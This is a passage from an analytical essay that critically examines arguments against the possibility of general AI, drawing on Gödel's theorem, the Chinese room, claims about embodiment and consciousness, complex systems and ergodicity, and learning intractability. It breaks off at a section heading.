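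Penrose's second argument is more original. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found it much more interesting than the first and complained that most people had ignored it. In Penrose's restatement, "I am F" is short for "F captures every method of mathematical proof that people could ever use". A mathematician reasons:

1. Suppose I am F.
2. Then F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added assumption "I am F".
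3. So G(F′) is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just derived G(F′) from the assumption that I am F, and F′ is supposed to contain everything I can derive from that assumption.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

The mathematician doesn't have to inspect F to verify that it is consistent, which avoids the trouble with step 4 of Lucas's argument. Chalmers objects that a reasoner who is certain of its own soundness can fall into contradiction whether or not it is a machine, so the assumption to give up may be that the mathematician has this certainty.

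Penrose answers that such certainty is harmless if it covers only claims that a particular computation never halts. He imagines a system B that asserts a claim of this kind if and only if it is true. B can believe in its own soundness without contradiction, so self-trust can be coherent. But B is sound by definition, and nobody has shown that people resemble it. Step 2 still depends on human methods of proof being sound, since otherwise "F is sound" would not follow from "I am F". So the second argument also needs the premise that people reason soundly and can be certain that they do.

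Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, concludes that Gödel's theorems alone do not imply that the mind is not a machine, a view he attributes to Gödel himself and other leading logicians. He also claims to prove that Lucas's method leads to an inconsistent arithmetic.

### Newer arguments from undecidability

An argument known online as the "infinite choice barrier" applies similar ideas to decisions in general. Let π be an algorithm that always gives an answer, let Φ(x) be the best answer to problem x, and let the loss measure how far π(x) is from Φ(x). According to the argument, if the range of problems is infinite and no program could list it, then for every ε > 0 there is a problem on which the loss is at least ε, so general AI is impossible.

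The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what programs do. Under Rice's theorem, if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can tell for every program whether it has the property. This is a limit on recognising programs, and it does not imply that no program has the property. For example, no program can tell for every program whether it always prints 0, but a program that always prints 0 is easy to write. Similarly, if "yes" is the best answer to every problem in the range, a program that always answers "yes" has no loss, so the theorem that the proof is meant to establish is false as stated.

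The argument can be repaired by assuming that no algorithm computes Φ. Every algorithm will then give a wrong answer somewhere, but as far as anyone knows, so will every person. Defenders of the barrier reply that people make such decisions anyway and are sometimes wrong, as when an entrepreneur acts on a hunch, but a program can guess too. They define general AI as a system that matches people, yet their theorem concerns a system that is nearly perfect on every problem, which people are not.

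They also argue that a program with a finite set of symbols cannot form a concept outside that set, and that a program limited to Newton's physics could therefore never have arrived at Einstein's. But Einstein published relativity in the ordinary alphabet and existing mathematical notation. A finite set of symbols can be combined in endlessly many ways, and some of those combinations can express new concepts.

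Buono (2026) is more careful about people. His draft paper, *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, argues that every consistent and sufficiently expressive "finite syntactic system" has at least one theorem it cannot produce on its own, and applies this to language models. He grants that human reasoning has the same limit if it is modeled as such a system. He leaves open whether a language model alone is expressive enough, though he thinks a model combined with a proof checker would be.

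The draft makes a technical error in claiming that a computer can always determine whether a system can derive a given statement by listing all the derivations. The list never ends, so the search will find a derivation if one exists but will run forever if none does. Gödel's theorem doesn't depend on this claim, so the basic limit still holds. But that limit doesn't distinguish computers from people, and a language model that sometimes contradicts itself doesn't meet the theorem's consistency condition.

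### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

The most rigorous recent result of this kind is a theorem by Rina Panigrahy of Google Research and Vatsal Sharan of the University of Southern California. Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, consider systems that may answer a question or decline to answer, and define three properties:

- *Accurate*: the system never gives a false answer.
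- *Trusted*: a certain group of people assume that it is accurate.
- *Human-level*: whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

They prove that no system has all three. In the simplest case, A is a system that checks whether programs always halt, and A always finishes and uses no randomness. One can write a program P that runs A to check whether P halts. If A outputs "yes", P runs forever. If A outputs anything else, including an abstention, P stops at once.

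If A answered "yes", it would be wrong, so an accurate A never does, and P therefore halts. People who assume that A is accurate can use this short argument to prove that P halts, but A can never give that answer. The full proof also covers systems that act at random or sometimes fail to finish. Retraining A to handle P doesn't help, because someone can write a new program about the retrained system.

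The theorem is correct, but its definitions are very strict. Under them, a system falls short of the human level if it fails a single problem constructed around its own answers. An accurate, trusted system could still solve every problem anyone has ever wanted to solve. The theorem doesn't apply to a system that occasionally makes mistakes, as every human mathematician does, or to an accurate system that people don't assume to be accurate. It therefore describes a trade-off between accuracy, trust and human-level ability, and doesn't rule out general AI if the definition of general AI allows a few errors. Turing made a similar point in a 1947 lecture, when he said that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent.

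Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for systems that give probabilities, which must be within 0.25 of the true probability. For any such system, some program halts with a probability of at least 0.99, yet the system always declines to answer about it. This standard is still severe because it applies to each program separately. Ordinarily, a forecaster is well calibrated if their probabilities are right on average, and one confident mistake has little effect on that average.

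People fail the same test. Suppose the program P displays its code to Alice, a careful expert, who can press "yes" to answer that P will halt. If she presses "yes" within a minute, P runs forever, and otherwise it stops. If Alice never gives a false answer, she cannot press "yes". Her colleagues, who assume that she is accurate, can prove that P will stop. By these definitions, Alice is therefore not a human-level reasoner. Panigrahy and Sharan write that they are not trying to separate human reasoning from all AI, and that the assumption of accuracy is crucial to their proof.

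### What a sound argument from logic would need

To succeed with an argument of this type, someone would have to identify a task that people can really do and prove that no program could do it, not even one that guesses, makes mistakes and corrects itself. They would have to hold people and programs to the same standard, rather than compare what a program can prove with what a person can reasonably believe. They would also need evidence that human reasoning is not subject to the same limit as programs.

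Human achievements alone cannot provide that evidence. Mathematicians have written only a finite amount, so a lookup table like the one for typed conversations could reproduce all of it. To show that people can do something no program can, we would have to know how they would answer infinitely many other questions, which would require a theory of how the brain reaches its answers. Penrose therefore turned to physics and proposed that human reasoning depends on an undiscovered quantum process that no program can reproduce. If physicists found such a process and showed that human reasoning depends on it, their finding would refute premise 3 without Gödel's theorem.

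## The view that intelligence needs a living body or brain

Penrose looked for an undiscovered process in the brain that no program can reproduce. Other opponents of general AI rely on the more familiar facts that brains, unlike programs, are alive, made of particular materials and part of a body. They too start from the observation that a computer only computes. To argue against general AI in the performance sense, they must show that a computer therefore cannot do some task that people do.

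### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one kind of story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but the program can answer "no" when asked, because the programmers supplied general information about restaurants. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used "strong AI" for the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands such stories. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

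Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with English rules for matching shapes to other shapes and handing some back. He doesn't know that the batches are background information, a story and some questions, or that the shapes he hands back are answers. He becomes so good at following the rules that nobody can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program understands nothing either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

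Searle later put the argument in numbered form. SIUE's *Searle*, a university summary, gives a version that runs roughly as follows:

1. Programs are purely formal. They operate on symbols by shape, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents. A belief that it is raining is about rain.
3. Formal operations on symbols are not enough to give the symbols a meaning.
4. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for having a mind.

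Searle thinks that brains have minds because of their causal powers, which depend on their chemistry and structure. A simulation of lactation produces no milk, and he sees no reason to expect a simulation of thought to produce thought. But he allows that Martians made of different stuff might have these powers, and so might an artificial machine, just as something other than chlorophyll might support photosynthesis. He regards this as an empirical question. He does deny that a machine could understand solely because it runs the right program.

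The best-known objection to Searle's Chinese room argument, the systems reply, is that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. The whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that if the man memorised everything and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle adds that if inputs, outputs and a program between them were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too.

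Searle's answer about memorising is weaker than it looks. The man could memorise a chess program and beat strong players without knowing the game, like the clerk who works through one by hand. A process in him would then be playing good chess, and a process in him might likewise understand Chinese. But Searle is right that good answers alone don't prove that it does, so a defender of the systems reply needs another reason to think so.

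This dispute hardly matters to whether a machine can do a task, because Searle assumes from the start that the answers are perfect. His premises don't imply that a system that only computes cannot do the task, and adding a premise that did would contradict his own story. He says outright that a system, such as a desk adding machine, can have human capacities in some area without any intentionality, the philosophers' term for the way thoughts are directed at things.

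Searle treats a simulated brain the same way. In another example, a man opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The system produces correct Chinese answers, but Searle denies that either the man or the pipes understand them. He also considers a robot whose behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's over a large range, and says people would be unable to resist crediting it with a mind until they learned it ran on a formal program. Such a robot would satisfy most performance definitions of general AI regardless of how it worked inside.

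### Briggs's paper test

The statistician William Briggs draws a stronger conclusion from a similar thought experiment. Briggs, in *The Paper Test Shows Why AGI Is Not Possible*, argues in effect:

1. At each tick of its clock, a computer is in a definite state, a pattern of 1s and 0s that someone could copy onto a sheet of paper.
2. A stack of these sheets, flipped in order like a child's animation, has the same content as the computer's run.
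3. The flipped paper is not alive, conscious or intelligent.
4. The computer differs only in that electricity does the flipping, which changes nothing.
5. So the computer is not intelligent, and AI will never become general AI.

Premise 3 groups several things together, including intelligence and having an inner life. If intelligence is the ability to do things, then whether a stack of paper is intelligent depends on what it can do. But hardly anyone thinks the paper has an inner life, and that makes it easy to agree that it isn't intelligent either.

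As Briggs describes it, the stack is a recording of the computer's run. If the user had typed a different question halfway through, the computer would have answered it, but the copied sheets can't change. That limit is not evidence about what the computer can do. For a fair comparison, someone would have to work out each sheet from the one before, using the computer's rules and any new input. The paper method would then get the same results, including any correct proof of a new theorem, which a mathematician could check and publish.

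The remaining difference is speed, which Briggs dismisses because switching a transistor faster doesn't bring it to life. That may be right about life, but speed greatly affects what a system can do in practice. In the simplest designs, a language model needs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce each word or piece of a word. At one operation a second, a person working through a trillion-parameter model on paper would need about 63,000 years per word. Nobody could use such a method to write a letter or break into a bank. A computer that does the same arithmetic in a fraction of a second might do both, so Briggs's conclusion that there is no reason for concern about AI doesn't follow from the paper test.

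Many of Briggs's readers objected that one could also list the atoms of a brain on paper. He replies that the obstacle is the brain's lack of a clock and discrete states, not the number of atoms. He says that brain activity changes continuously, and that some of the brain's matter is in quantum states that have no exact values to write down. He also thinks that a person thinks with the whole body, not just the brain.

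Brains do differ from digital computers in most of these ways. To show that this limits what computers can do, Briggs would need to identify a human task that depends on details no approximation can capture, and he doesn't name one. Brains are also warm, wet and full of random fluctuations, which is a reason to doubt that exact values matter much. A skill that depended on the hundredth decimal place of a voltage would be unreliable in a living brain too.

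### Denning on tacit knowledge

The computer scientist Peter Denning does say what he expects computers to fail at. Denning (2026), in *Turing's Mistake*, argues that researchers have wrongly followed Turing in assuming that intelligence can exist without a body. His main reason is tacit knowledge, the knowledge that people have but cannot put into words. The publisher's announcement of the book, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five forms of it:

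- common sense
- everyday interactions with other people and with the environment
- feelings and perceptions
- performance skills, such as playing the violin
- social and historical culture

Denning's evidence includes Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down common-sense facts for computers. After forty years it had 25 million entries, but Denning judges that they still didn't provide enough common sense to make a program an expert. His other example is a virtuoso violinist who can't describe to a pupil how to play beautifully.

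His argument can be set out as follows:

1. Human-level intelligence depends on tacit knowledge.
2. A computer can use only what exists in some physical encoding, as data or instructions.
3. People cannot put their tacit knowledge into such an encoding.
4. So a computer cannot have that knowledge, and cannot match people at tasks that depend on it.

This argument does go from "it only computes" to "it cannot do the task", between premise 3 and the conclusion. That step is valid only if every encoding has to come from people who can say what they know. Kurt Fenstermacher rejected that assumption in a 2005 abstract, reproduced in Meta-Guide's *Can artificial intelligence generate tacit knowledge?* He pointed out that knowledge people can't explain may still be possible to represent formally.

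Cyc was a good test of one method, in which people write the knowledge down. The Eponymous Pickle's *AI and Tacit Knowledge* (2021) quotes the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati on a lecture in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, contrasted this method with learning. A learning system gets examples, and nobody has to state the rule behind them. To teach a network the violin, engineers could record the sound and arm movements of many performances and train the network to predict each next movement. If it learned to play well, its parameters would physically encode a skill that no violinist had put into words. Human pupils also depend on demonstration and correction, and some become virtuosos even though Denning's virtuoso can't describe the skill to them either.

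Mathematicians can state the rules for checking a proof, but not for finding the idea behind one. They often attribute such ideas to intuition, which the announcement of Denning's book classes as tacit knowledge. In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that one of its language models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad within the contestants' time limit, and that the competition's coordinators had graded this as a gold-medal score. The model had learned from mathematical writing and from practice on problems, without being given rules for finding ideas.

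This refutes the general claim that a computer can't acquire a skill that nobody can put into words, but it doesn't show that computers can acquire all five of Denning's forms. Mathematics is a favourable case, because mathematicians publish their results and an examiner can mark an answer right or wrong. A nurse's touch when turning a patient in bed leaves far fewer records, and robots have made slower progress with physical skills than language models have with text.

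Denning expects neural networks to form a "machine tacit knowledge" that people cannot understand. He thinks it will remain alien to ours and fall short of human general intelligence, and he may be right. But he grants that machines can have tacit knowledge, so premise 2 no longer rules it out. The dispute is then about how much human tacit knowledge a machine can pick up from recordings, conversation and practice.

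He also argues that a robot without a biological body could not grasp how a musician feels when playing. This is a point about consciousness if he means the feeling itself. But if he means that the feeling guides the playing, a learning system could in principle detect its effects in the sound and the movement of the bow.

### Lerchner and Seth on consciousness

Two recent papers argue that computation is not enough for consciousness. Neither claims to have established a limit on intelligence, though it is easy to read them that way.

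Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, starts from the standard account of what it means for a physical system to carry out a computation. Suppose that a chip passes from physical state p to physical state p′, while the computation passes from symbol state A to symbol state A′. The chip carries out the computation if there is a mapping f from physical states to symbol states such that

f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′.

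Lerchner asks where f comes from. The voltage in a chip may rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts, a real physical change, and still count as the same symbol. In his view, this is only because somebody has decided to treat that range of voltages as one symbol. He calls this somebody a "mapmaker" and argues that a mapmaker must already have experiences. He concludes that computation presupposes an experiencing being and cannot create one. He calls the belief that it can the abstraction fallacy.

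Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, but PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) notes that he was not giving his employer's views. He allows that an artificial system might be conscious if its physical make-up, rather than its program, made it so, and therefore does not hold that only living things can be conscious.

Computation may not need a mapmaker. Engineers choose the voltage ranges, but once they have built the chip, its transistors respond in nearly the same way to 2.0 and 2.1 volts whether or not anyone interprets them. Even if Lerchner is right, his argument doesn't limit what a machine can do. He says that the machine would go through the same physical operations even if its symbols referred to nothing. Likewise, an autopilot would keep an aircraft level even if everyone on board were asleep. Lerchner also recommends treating general AI as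 a powerful tool without feelings, which suggests that he doesn't think it is impossible.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth separates intelligence from consciousness. He adopts a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. His biological naturalism is the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He doesn't claim to have proved this view, and he allows that life need not be based on carbon.

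Seth argues that what a brain does is hard to separate from what it is made of, unlike in a computer. Nitric oxide, which carries signals between neurons, spreads freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Some neurons may fire partly to prevent damaging chemicals from building up, in which case their signals help keep the cell alive. Living cells also continually rebuild themselves, unlike computers. Seth connects this with the theory that brains work by predicting their sensory inputs, including those from inside the body. He thinks these predictions serve above all to keep the organism alive by regulating its body, and that emotions are experiences of that regulation.

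In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a reply to Seth, Kleiner objects that most of these properties may not be unique to living systems. If so, an artificial system might have them too.

To get from either paper to a limit on ability, one needs an extra premise, namely that some task can be done only by a conscious or living system. A Brazilian magazine supplied one when it reported on Lerchner's paper. Superinteressante's *IAs nunca serão conscientes, diz pesquisador do Google* remarks, before it turns to his argument, that without consciousness there is no thought. The full argument would then be:

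1. No program is conscious.
2. Only a conscious system can do task T.
3. So no program can do task T.

This argument is valid, but supporting premise 1 does not establish premise 2. Showing that people use consciousness when they do T does not establish it either, because there may be other ways to do T. For example, people pull their hands off a hot stove because it hurts, but an electric motor can have a switch that cuts the power when it overheats. Anyone who asserts premise 2 should name T, and will have to withdraw the claim about T if an unconscious machine does it.

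Seth considers the possibility that consciousness is useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence. He also considers what he calls a more provocative possibility, that computers will never adequately simulate some of the biological organisation behind intelligence. This would limit what computers can do even if intelligence didn't depend on consciousness. Either possibility could be true, but Seth doesn't claim that either is, and he doesn't identify a task that computers must fail.

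### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle observed that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave people drenched, and asked why anyone should expect a simulation of understanding to understand. Seth and Lerchner make similar comparisons. Lerchner gives the example of a chip that simulates photosynthesis, which may model every step correctly but won't make any glucose. He distinguishes simulating a process from instantiating it, which means actually carrying it out.

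A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* gives the counterexample of a simulated calculator, which really does add and multiply. Suppose a shopkeeper adds 27 and 15 using a program that simulates every circuit of a pocket calculator. The simulated display reads 42. The calculator doesn't exist, but 42 is the real sum, and the shopkeeper can charge it to a customer. By contrast, a weather program that predicts 42 millimetres of rain doesn't make the shop wet.

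A storm consists of moving air and water, and representing these in a computer doesn't create any. Adding, however, is just getting from two numbers to their sum, so anything that reliably does this is adding, whether it uses beads, gears or a simulation of gears. Seth states the general rule that a simulation of something is guaranteed to be the real thing only if computation is sufficient for that thing.

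If intelligence is defined by performance, most intellectual work resembles the sum. Its products are translations, diagnoses, plans, legal arguments and proofs, and a valid proof is just as valid if a simulated mathematician found it. Seth accepts that sufficiently accurate simulations of intelligence may count as real cases of it, because intelligence is broadly about doing. He mentions that computers play chess, or a version of it, without a humanlike understanding of the game. Seth and his opponents disagree about whether consciousness resembles the sum or the storm, and the example of the shopkeeper's calculator doesn't resolve that disagreement.

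Simulated physical work has no physical effect until someone connects the computer to the world. A simulated surgeon closes no wounds, just as a simulated storm gets nothing wet. But if the same program receives images from a camera, controls a robot's arms, and runs fast enough to keep up with the patient's bleeding, it can stitch a real wound. General AI that included manual work would therefore need a body in the sense of sensors and limbs, but this gives no reason to think the body must be alive.

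Lerchner's comparison with artificial hearts is a better warning that a simulated brain might lack some human abilities. A mechanical heart pumps blood rather than just simulating a heart, but it doesn't release hormones or exchange signals with the nervous system as a natural heart does. He says that patients with mechanical hearts often suffer subtle problems as a result. A simulated brain that copied only the electrical signals between neurons might similarly lack something that people need for certain tasks. As with the chips that replaced neurons one at a time, this would be a permanent obstacle only if no program could compute what was missing.

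### Impossible by definition

Someone may reply that a machine could do all these tasks and still not be intelligent, because intelligence belongs only to living things. Let L(p) mean that a computer running program p is alive, and let C(p) mean that it can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. The proposal is to define general intelligence as both together:

G(p) = L(p) ∧ C(p).

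On this view, if no computer is alive, then ∀p ¬G(p) follows without any evidence about C(p). The conclusion would hold whether computers never learned to write a competent letter or came to run every hospital and law firm better than people do, so we can't use it to predict which will happen.

Similarly, computers may not enter the world chess championship, so no computer can be world champion. But Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, so the lack of a computer champion doesn't show that people play better.

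There can be good reasons to reserve a word for living things, for example in deciding which beings can be harmed. But people who use "intelligent" this way still need another word for C, and they can disagree about whether a computer could have C just as before. Briggs comes close to this position. He grants that the paper and the computer have the same content, denies that either is intelligent, and doesn't mention any result the computer would fail to produce.

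Some of Searle's opponents made a similar move. They replied to his Chinese room argument that AI need not be limited to computers, because engineers might one day build devices with whatever causal powers the brain turns out to have. Searle had no objection to such devices, but he complained that this reply redefined AI as whatever artificially produces thought, and so replaced a precise claim about computation with one that nobody could test. A definition of intelligence that excludes every machine in advance also makes the claim untestable.

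## The view that human intelligence cannot be modelled or learned

Even if some program on Turing's endless list is generally intelligent, people can run it only if they can write it or find it by training. Some opponents of general AI argue that nobody will do either. They accept that brains are physical, and they don't rely on Gödel's theorem or any special property of living tissue.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and the world it takes place in are too irregular for any model to capture. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, and her colleagues argue that even an engineer with a perfect supply of examples of human behaviour would need an astronomical amount of time to learn from them. Both arguments are about what is impossible in practice. Landgrebe and Smith claim that general AI will never exist, while van Rooij and her colleagues make their firmest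 claims about the next few decades.

### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith make their case at length in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025). They distinguish complex systems from logic systems, whose behaviour can be captured in explicit equations. In a complex system, the parts affect one another, several forces act at once, and energy keeps flowing in and out. The system evolves, and its behaviour depends on context. It has no stable "phase space", meaning that no fixed set of possible states covers everything it might do. Landgrebe and Smith count all organisms and inanimate nature as complex systems.

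William Rapaport is a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs the book's argument in eight steps. The essential ones are roughly these:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
2. To emulate a system, people need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
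3. The brain is a complex system.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. So nobody can engineer general AI.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that people can build partial models of complex systems, and give the example of language models, which produce mostly correct syntax. But they think nobody can model the total behaviour of a brain. They also think that intelligence needs the whole brain to be working, because drugs and diseases that disturb only part of it do so much damage. That damage is evidence only about what brains need. A machine might not need the same things, just as aircraft fly without the bones that birds need.

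### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

The mathematical support for premise 4 comes from the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, one die rolled a million times and a million dice rolled once will both average about 3.5. For a quantity X that changes over time t, the condition is

lim_{T→∞} (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X].

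The left side is the average over time along a single history, and the right side is the average over all possible histories. A process is non-ergodic if the average over time never converges, or if it converges to a value other than E[X]. What an observer sees along one history then depends on where it started and what has happened since.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from Ole Peters, who has written on ergodicity in economics. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average across players grows by 5% a round, because

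½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05.

But a player who keeps going will get about as many bad tosses as good ones, and one of each multiplies their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Per round, that is a factor of

√0.9 ≈ 0.949,

or a loss of about 5%. Suppose that everyone starts with $100 and plays a hundred rounds. The expected wealth is then about $13,000, but a player with fifty good tosses and fifty bad ones has 52 cents left. A few extremely lucky players account for the high average, which is therefore a terrible guide to what will happen to anyone in particular.

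However, a program could learn this gamble from a few hundred rounds. It could work out the two multipliers and the odds, then predict that nearly everyone will end up poor. It could also calculate the change in the logarithm of a player's wealth each round, which is either log 1.5 or log 0.6. The average of that change over time is the same as its average across players. So a process can be non-ergodic in one respect and still have simple rules that a learner can find.

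Landgrebe and Smith concede that their example does not generalise to real complex systems. They say nobody can treat such systems as having recurrent patterns. Their argument depends much more on this claim than on the gamble, and the claim seems too strong. The atmosphere is a complex system by their definition, yet it has seasons, and forecasters predict tomorrow's temperature fairly well. People are also quite regular in many ways, such as when they sleep and which side of the road they drive on.

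### When conditions change after training

The next step of the argument concerns machine learning. Suppose that f is a trained program, each xᵢ is an input from the training data, and yᵢ is the right output for it. The loss ℓ measures how bad an answer is. Training tries to make the average loss on the n examples small:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

What matters to a user is the expected loss on new cases,

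R(f) = E_{(x,y)∼D}[ℓ(f(x), y)],

where D is the distribution of cases, meaning how likely each kind of case is. If the training examples and the new cases come from the same D, statistical theory can guarantee under suitable conditions that R̂ is close to R. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this never holds for human intelligence. Because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, the distribution D₁ that a program meets in use will always differ from the distribution D₀ on which it trained. Excellent results in training then give "no guarantee as to future performance".

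That is correct, but a program can perform well without a guarantee. Suppose two programs have trained on sums of numbers with up to four digits. One has memorised the answers, and the other has learned to add column by column and carry. Neither makes mistakes on these sums, so R̂ is zero for both. On ten-digit numbers, the first program fails and the second succeeds. Their training results are identical, so those results can't guarantee success on longer numbers. But the program that carries does exist, and training might find it.

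Part of the guarantee can survive a change in conditions too. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, then

R₁(f) ≤ R₀(f) + d(D₀, D₁),

where R₀ and R₁ are the expected losses before and after the change, and d is the largest change in the probability of any event. A program that errs in 1% of cases will therefore err in at most 6% if no event's probability has changed by more than five percentage points. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly reply that nobody knows how large d will be in an open world, and that it may sometimes be very large. In those cases, whether the program copes depends on whether it has learned something that still holds under the new conditions, as the rule for carrying does.

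To get from "no guarantee" to "impossible", Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that training can never find enough of these lasting regularities, and they don't. At the end of their paper, they ask whether learning systems can acquire models that stay reliable while conditions keep changing, and write that they "remain confident" the answer is no. The mathematics of ergodicity does not establish that answer, though their confidence may turn out to be justified. They also predict that machines will fail on material unlike their training data, which experiments can test.

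### Brains face changing conditions too

Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this intelligence. But evolution and experience shaped every brain, and both lie entirely in the past. No brain has samples of the future to learn from. If no system shaped by the past could cope with changed conditions, brains could not cope with them either.

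So brains must have something that carries over from old conditions to new ones. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that nobody can model this or train it into a machine. That may be true, but brains and machines face the same non-ergodic world, so they would need a reason other than non-ergodicity to think so.

They also exaggerate how well people manage without preparation. A pilot who has never trained to fly by instruments and enters thick cloud often loses control within minutes, because the human sense of balance evolved on the ground and gives a false impression of which way is up. People adapt to many new conditions but fail badly in others, so a machine could match them without coping with every new condition.

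The second edition of the book adds an argument about practical intelligence, which works unconsciously and, according to Landgrebe and Smith, underlies the rest of human thought. They say that no one could ever provide relevant training data for it. This argument resembles Denning's about tacit knowledge and has the same weakness, because a machine might learn such skills from recordings of people using them. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no possible recordings could contain enough information for a machine to do so.

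### Rapaport's reply

Rapaport distinguishes two claims within premise 4. The "Epistemic Cannot" means that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems. The "Logical Cannot" means that no such method can exist. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but give evidence only for the first. Their example of mathematical impossibility is that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will halt. This has been proved by contradiction, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book.

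The book considers whether new mathematics might help, but says this would take discoveries even more far-reaching than Newton's and Leibniz's invention of calculus. It cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such a revolution. Rapaport replies that people before Newton could have argued the same way, and that two great physicists can be wrong about the future of mathematics. He also points out that Landgrebe and Smith come close to defining complex systems as those that nobody can model predictively, which makes premise 4 nearly true by definition. The argument then depends mainly on premise 3, that the brain is a complex system in this sense. A textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite instead describes such systems as algorithmic.

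Landgrebe and Smith now describe their thesis as one about "in-practice unobtainability", so showing that their argument doesn't establish a logical impossibility isn't enough to defeat it. A permanent practical barrier would prevent general AI just as a logical impossibility would. Rapaport's more damaging point is that they give little reason to think the barrier is permanent. Nobody knows a method today, and eminent people doubt there will ever be one. This is some evidence, but hardly enough to conclude that general AI will never be built.

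Rapaport also rejects premise 1. Like Zanichelli and colleagues, he distinguishes simulation from emulation. He thinks general AI needs only a simulation, and quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." He adds that the simulation need not be of a particular person, since people vary a great deal in ability and a machine would only have to fall within the human range.

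His objection to premise 2 is that a useful model doesn't have to be accurate in every respect. The book says that inexact predictions aren't good enough for a machine that replaces people in complex tasks, and that self-driving cars need the reliability of mathematical proof, but human drivers have never been that reliable. Rapaport, following the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, adds that all thinking leaves things out, and that anyone who tried to consider everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

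Landgrebe and Smith reply that the errors of an approximate model of a complex system grow exponentially. This is a serious problem for long predictions. Weather forecasters deal with it by starting again from fresh observations several times a day. Similarly, a driver has to predict the traffic only a few seconds ahead and can keep looking at the road. An agent that keeps observing can correct its errors before they grow large.

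In 2023 Rapaport thought that statistical learning could produce general AI only if combined with other methods, such as programs that reason with explicit rules. His reply is therefore not a defence of language models, and it doesn't depend on the success of any present design.

### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer the mathematical proof that Rapaport found missing. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they assume for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation. On that assumption the right program exists, but they argue that finding it by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow too fast as the problem gets larger.

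For a problem of size n = 300, a method that takes n² steps needs 90,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists call a method tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. They call a problem NP-hard if a tractable method for it would yield tractable methods for a huge family of other problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no tractable methods, but nobody has proved it.

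Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example is a pair (s, b), in which s is a situation and b is something a person might do in it. Both are written as strings of 0s and 1s, with n digits for the situation. The examples come from a distribution D. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours, and let B_s be the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s. The AI-by-Learning problem is then:

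- *Given:* a memory limit K and a way of drawing examples from D.
- *Task:* find a program A, no longer than K, such that with probability at least δ(n)

Pr_{s∼Dₙ}[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side of the inequality is the probability that A does something human in a situation drawn from D. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is how often a program would do so by choosing at random. The margin ε(n) and the method's probability of success δ(n) can be very small, as long as they don't shrink faster than 1/n^d for some fixed number d. If there are four possible behaviours and only one is human, choosing at random succeeds 25% of the time. With n = 100 and ε(n) = 1/n², Dr. Ingenia's program has to succeed only 25.01% of the time, and her method can fail on most attempts.

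The imagined engineer has other advantages over real engineers. Her examples contain no errors or bias. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and a program that meets the standard certainly exists. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that if even her problem is intractable, the problem real engineers face must be at least as hard.

### The Ingenia theorem

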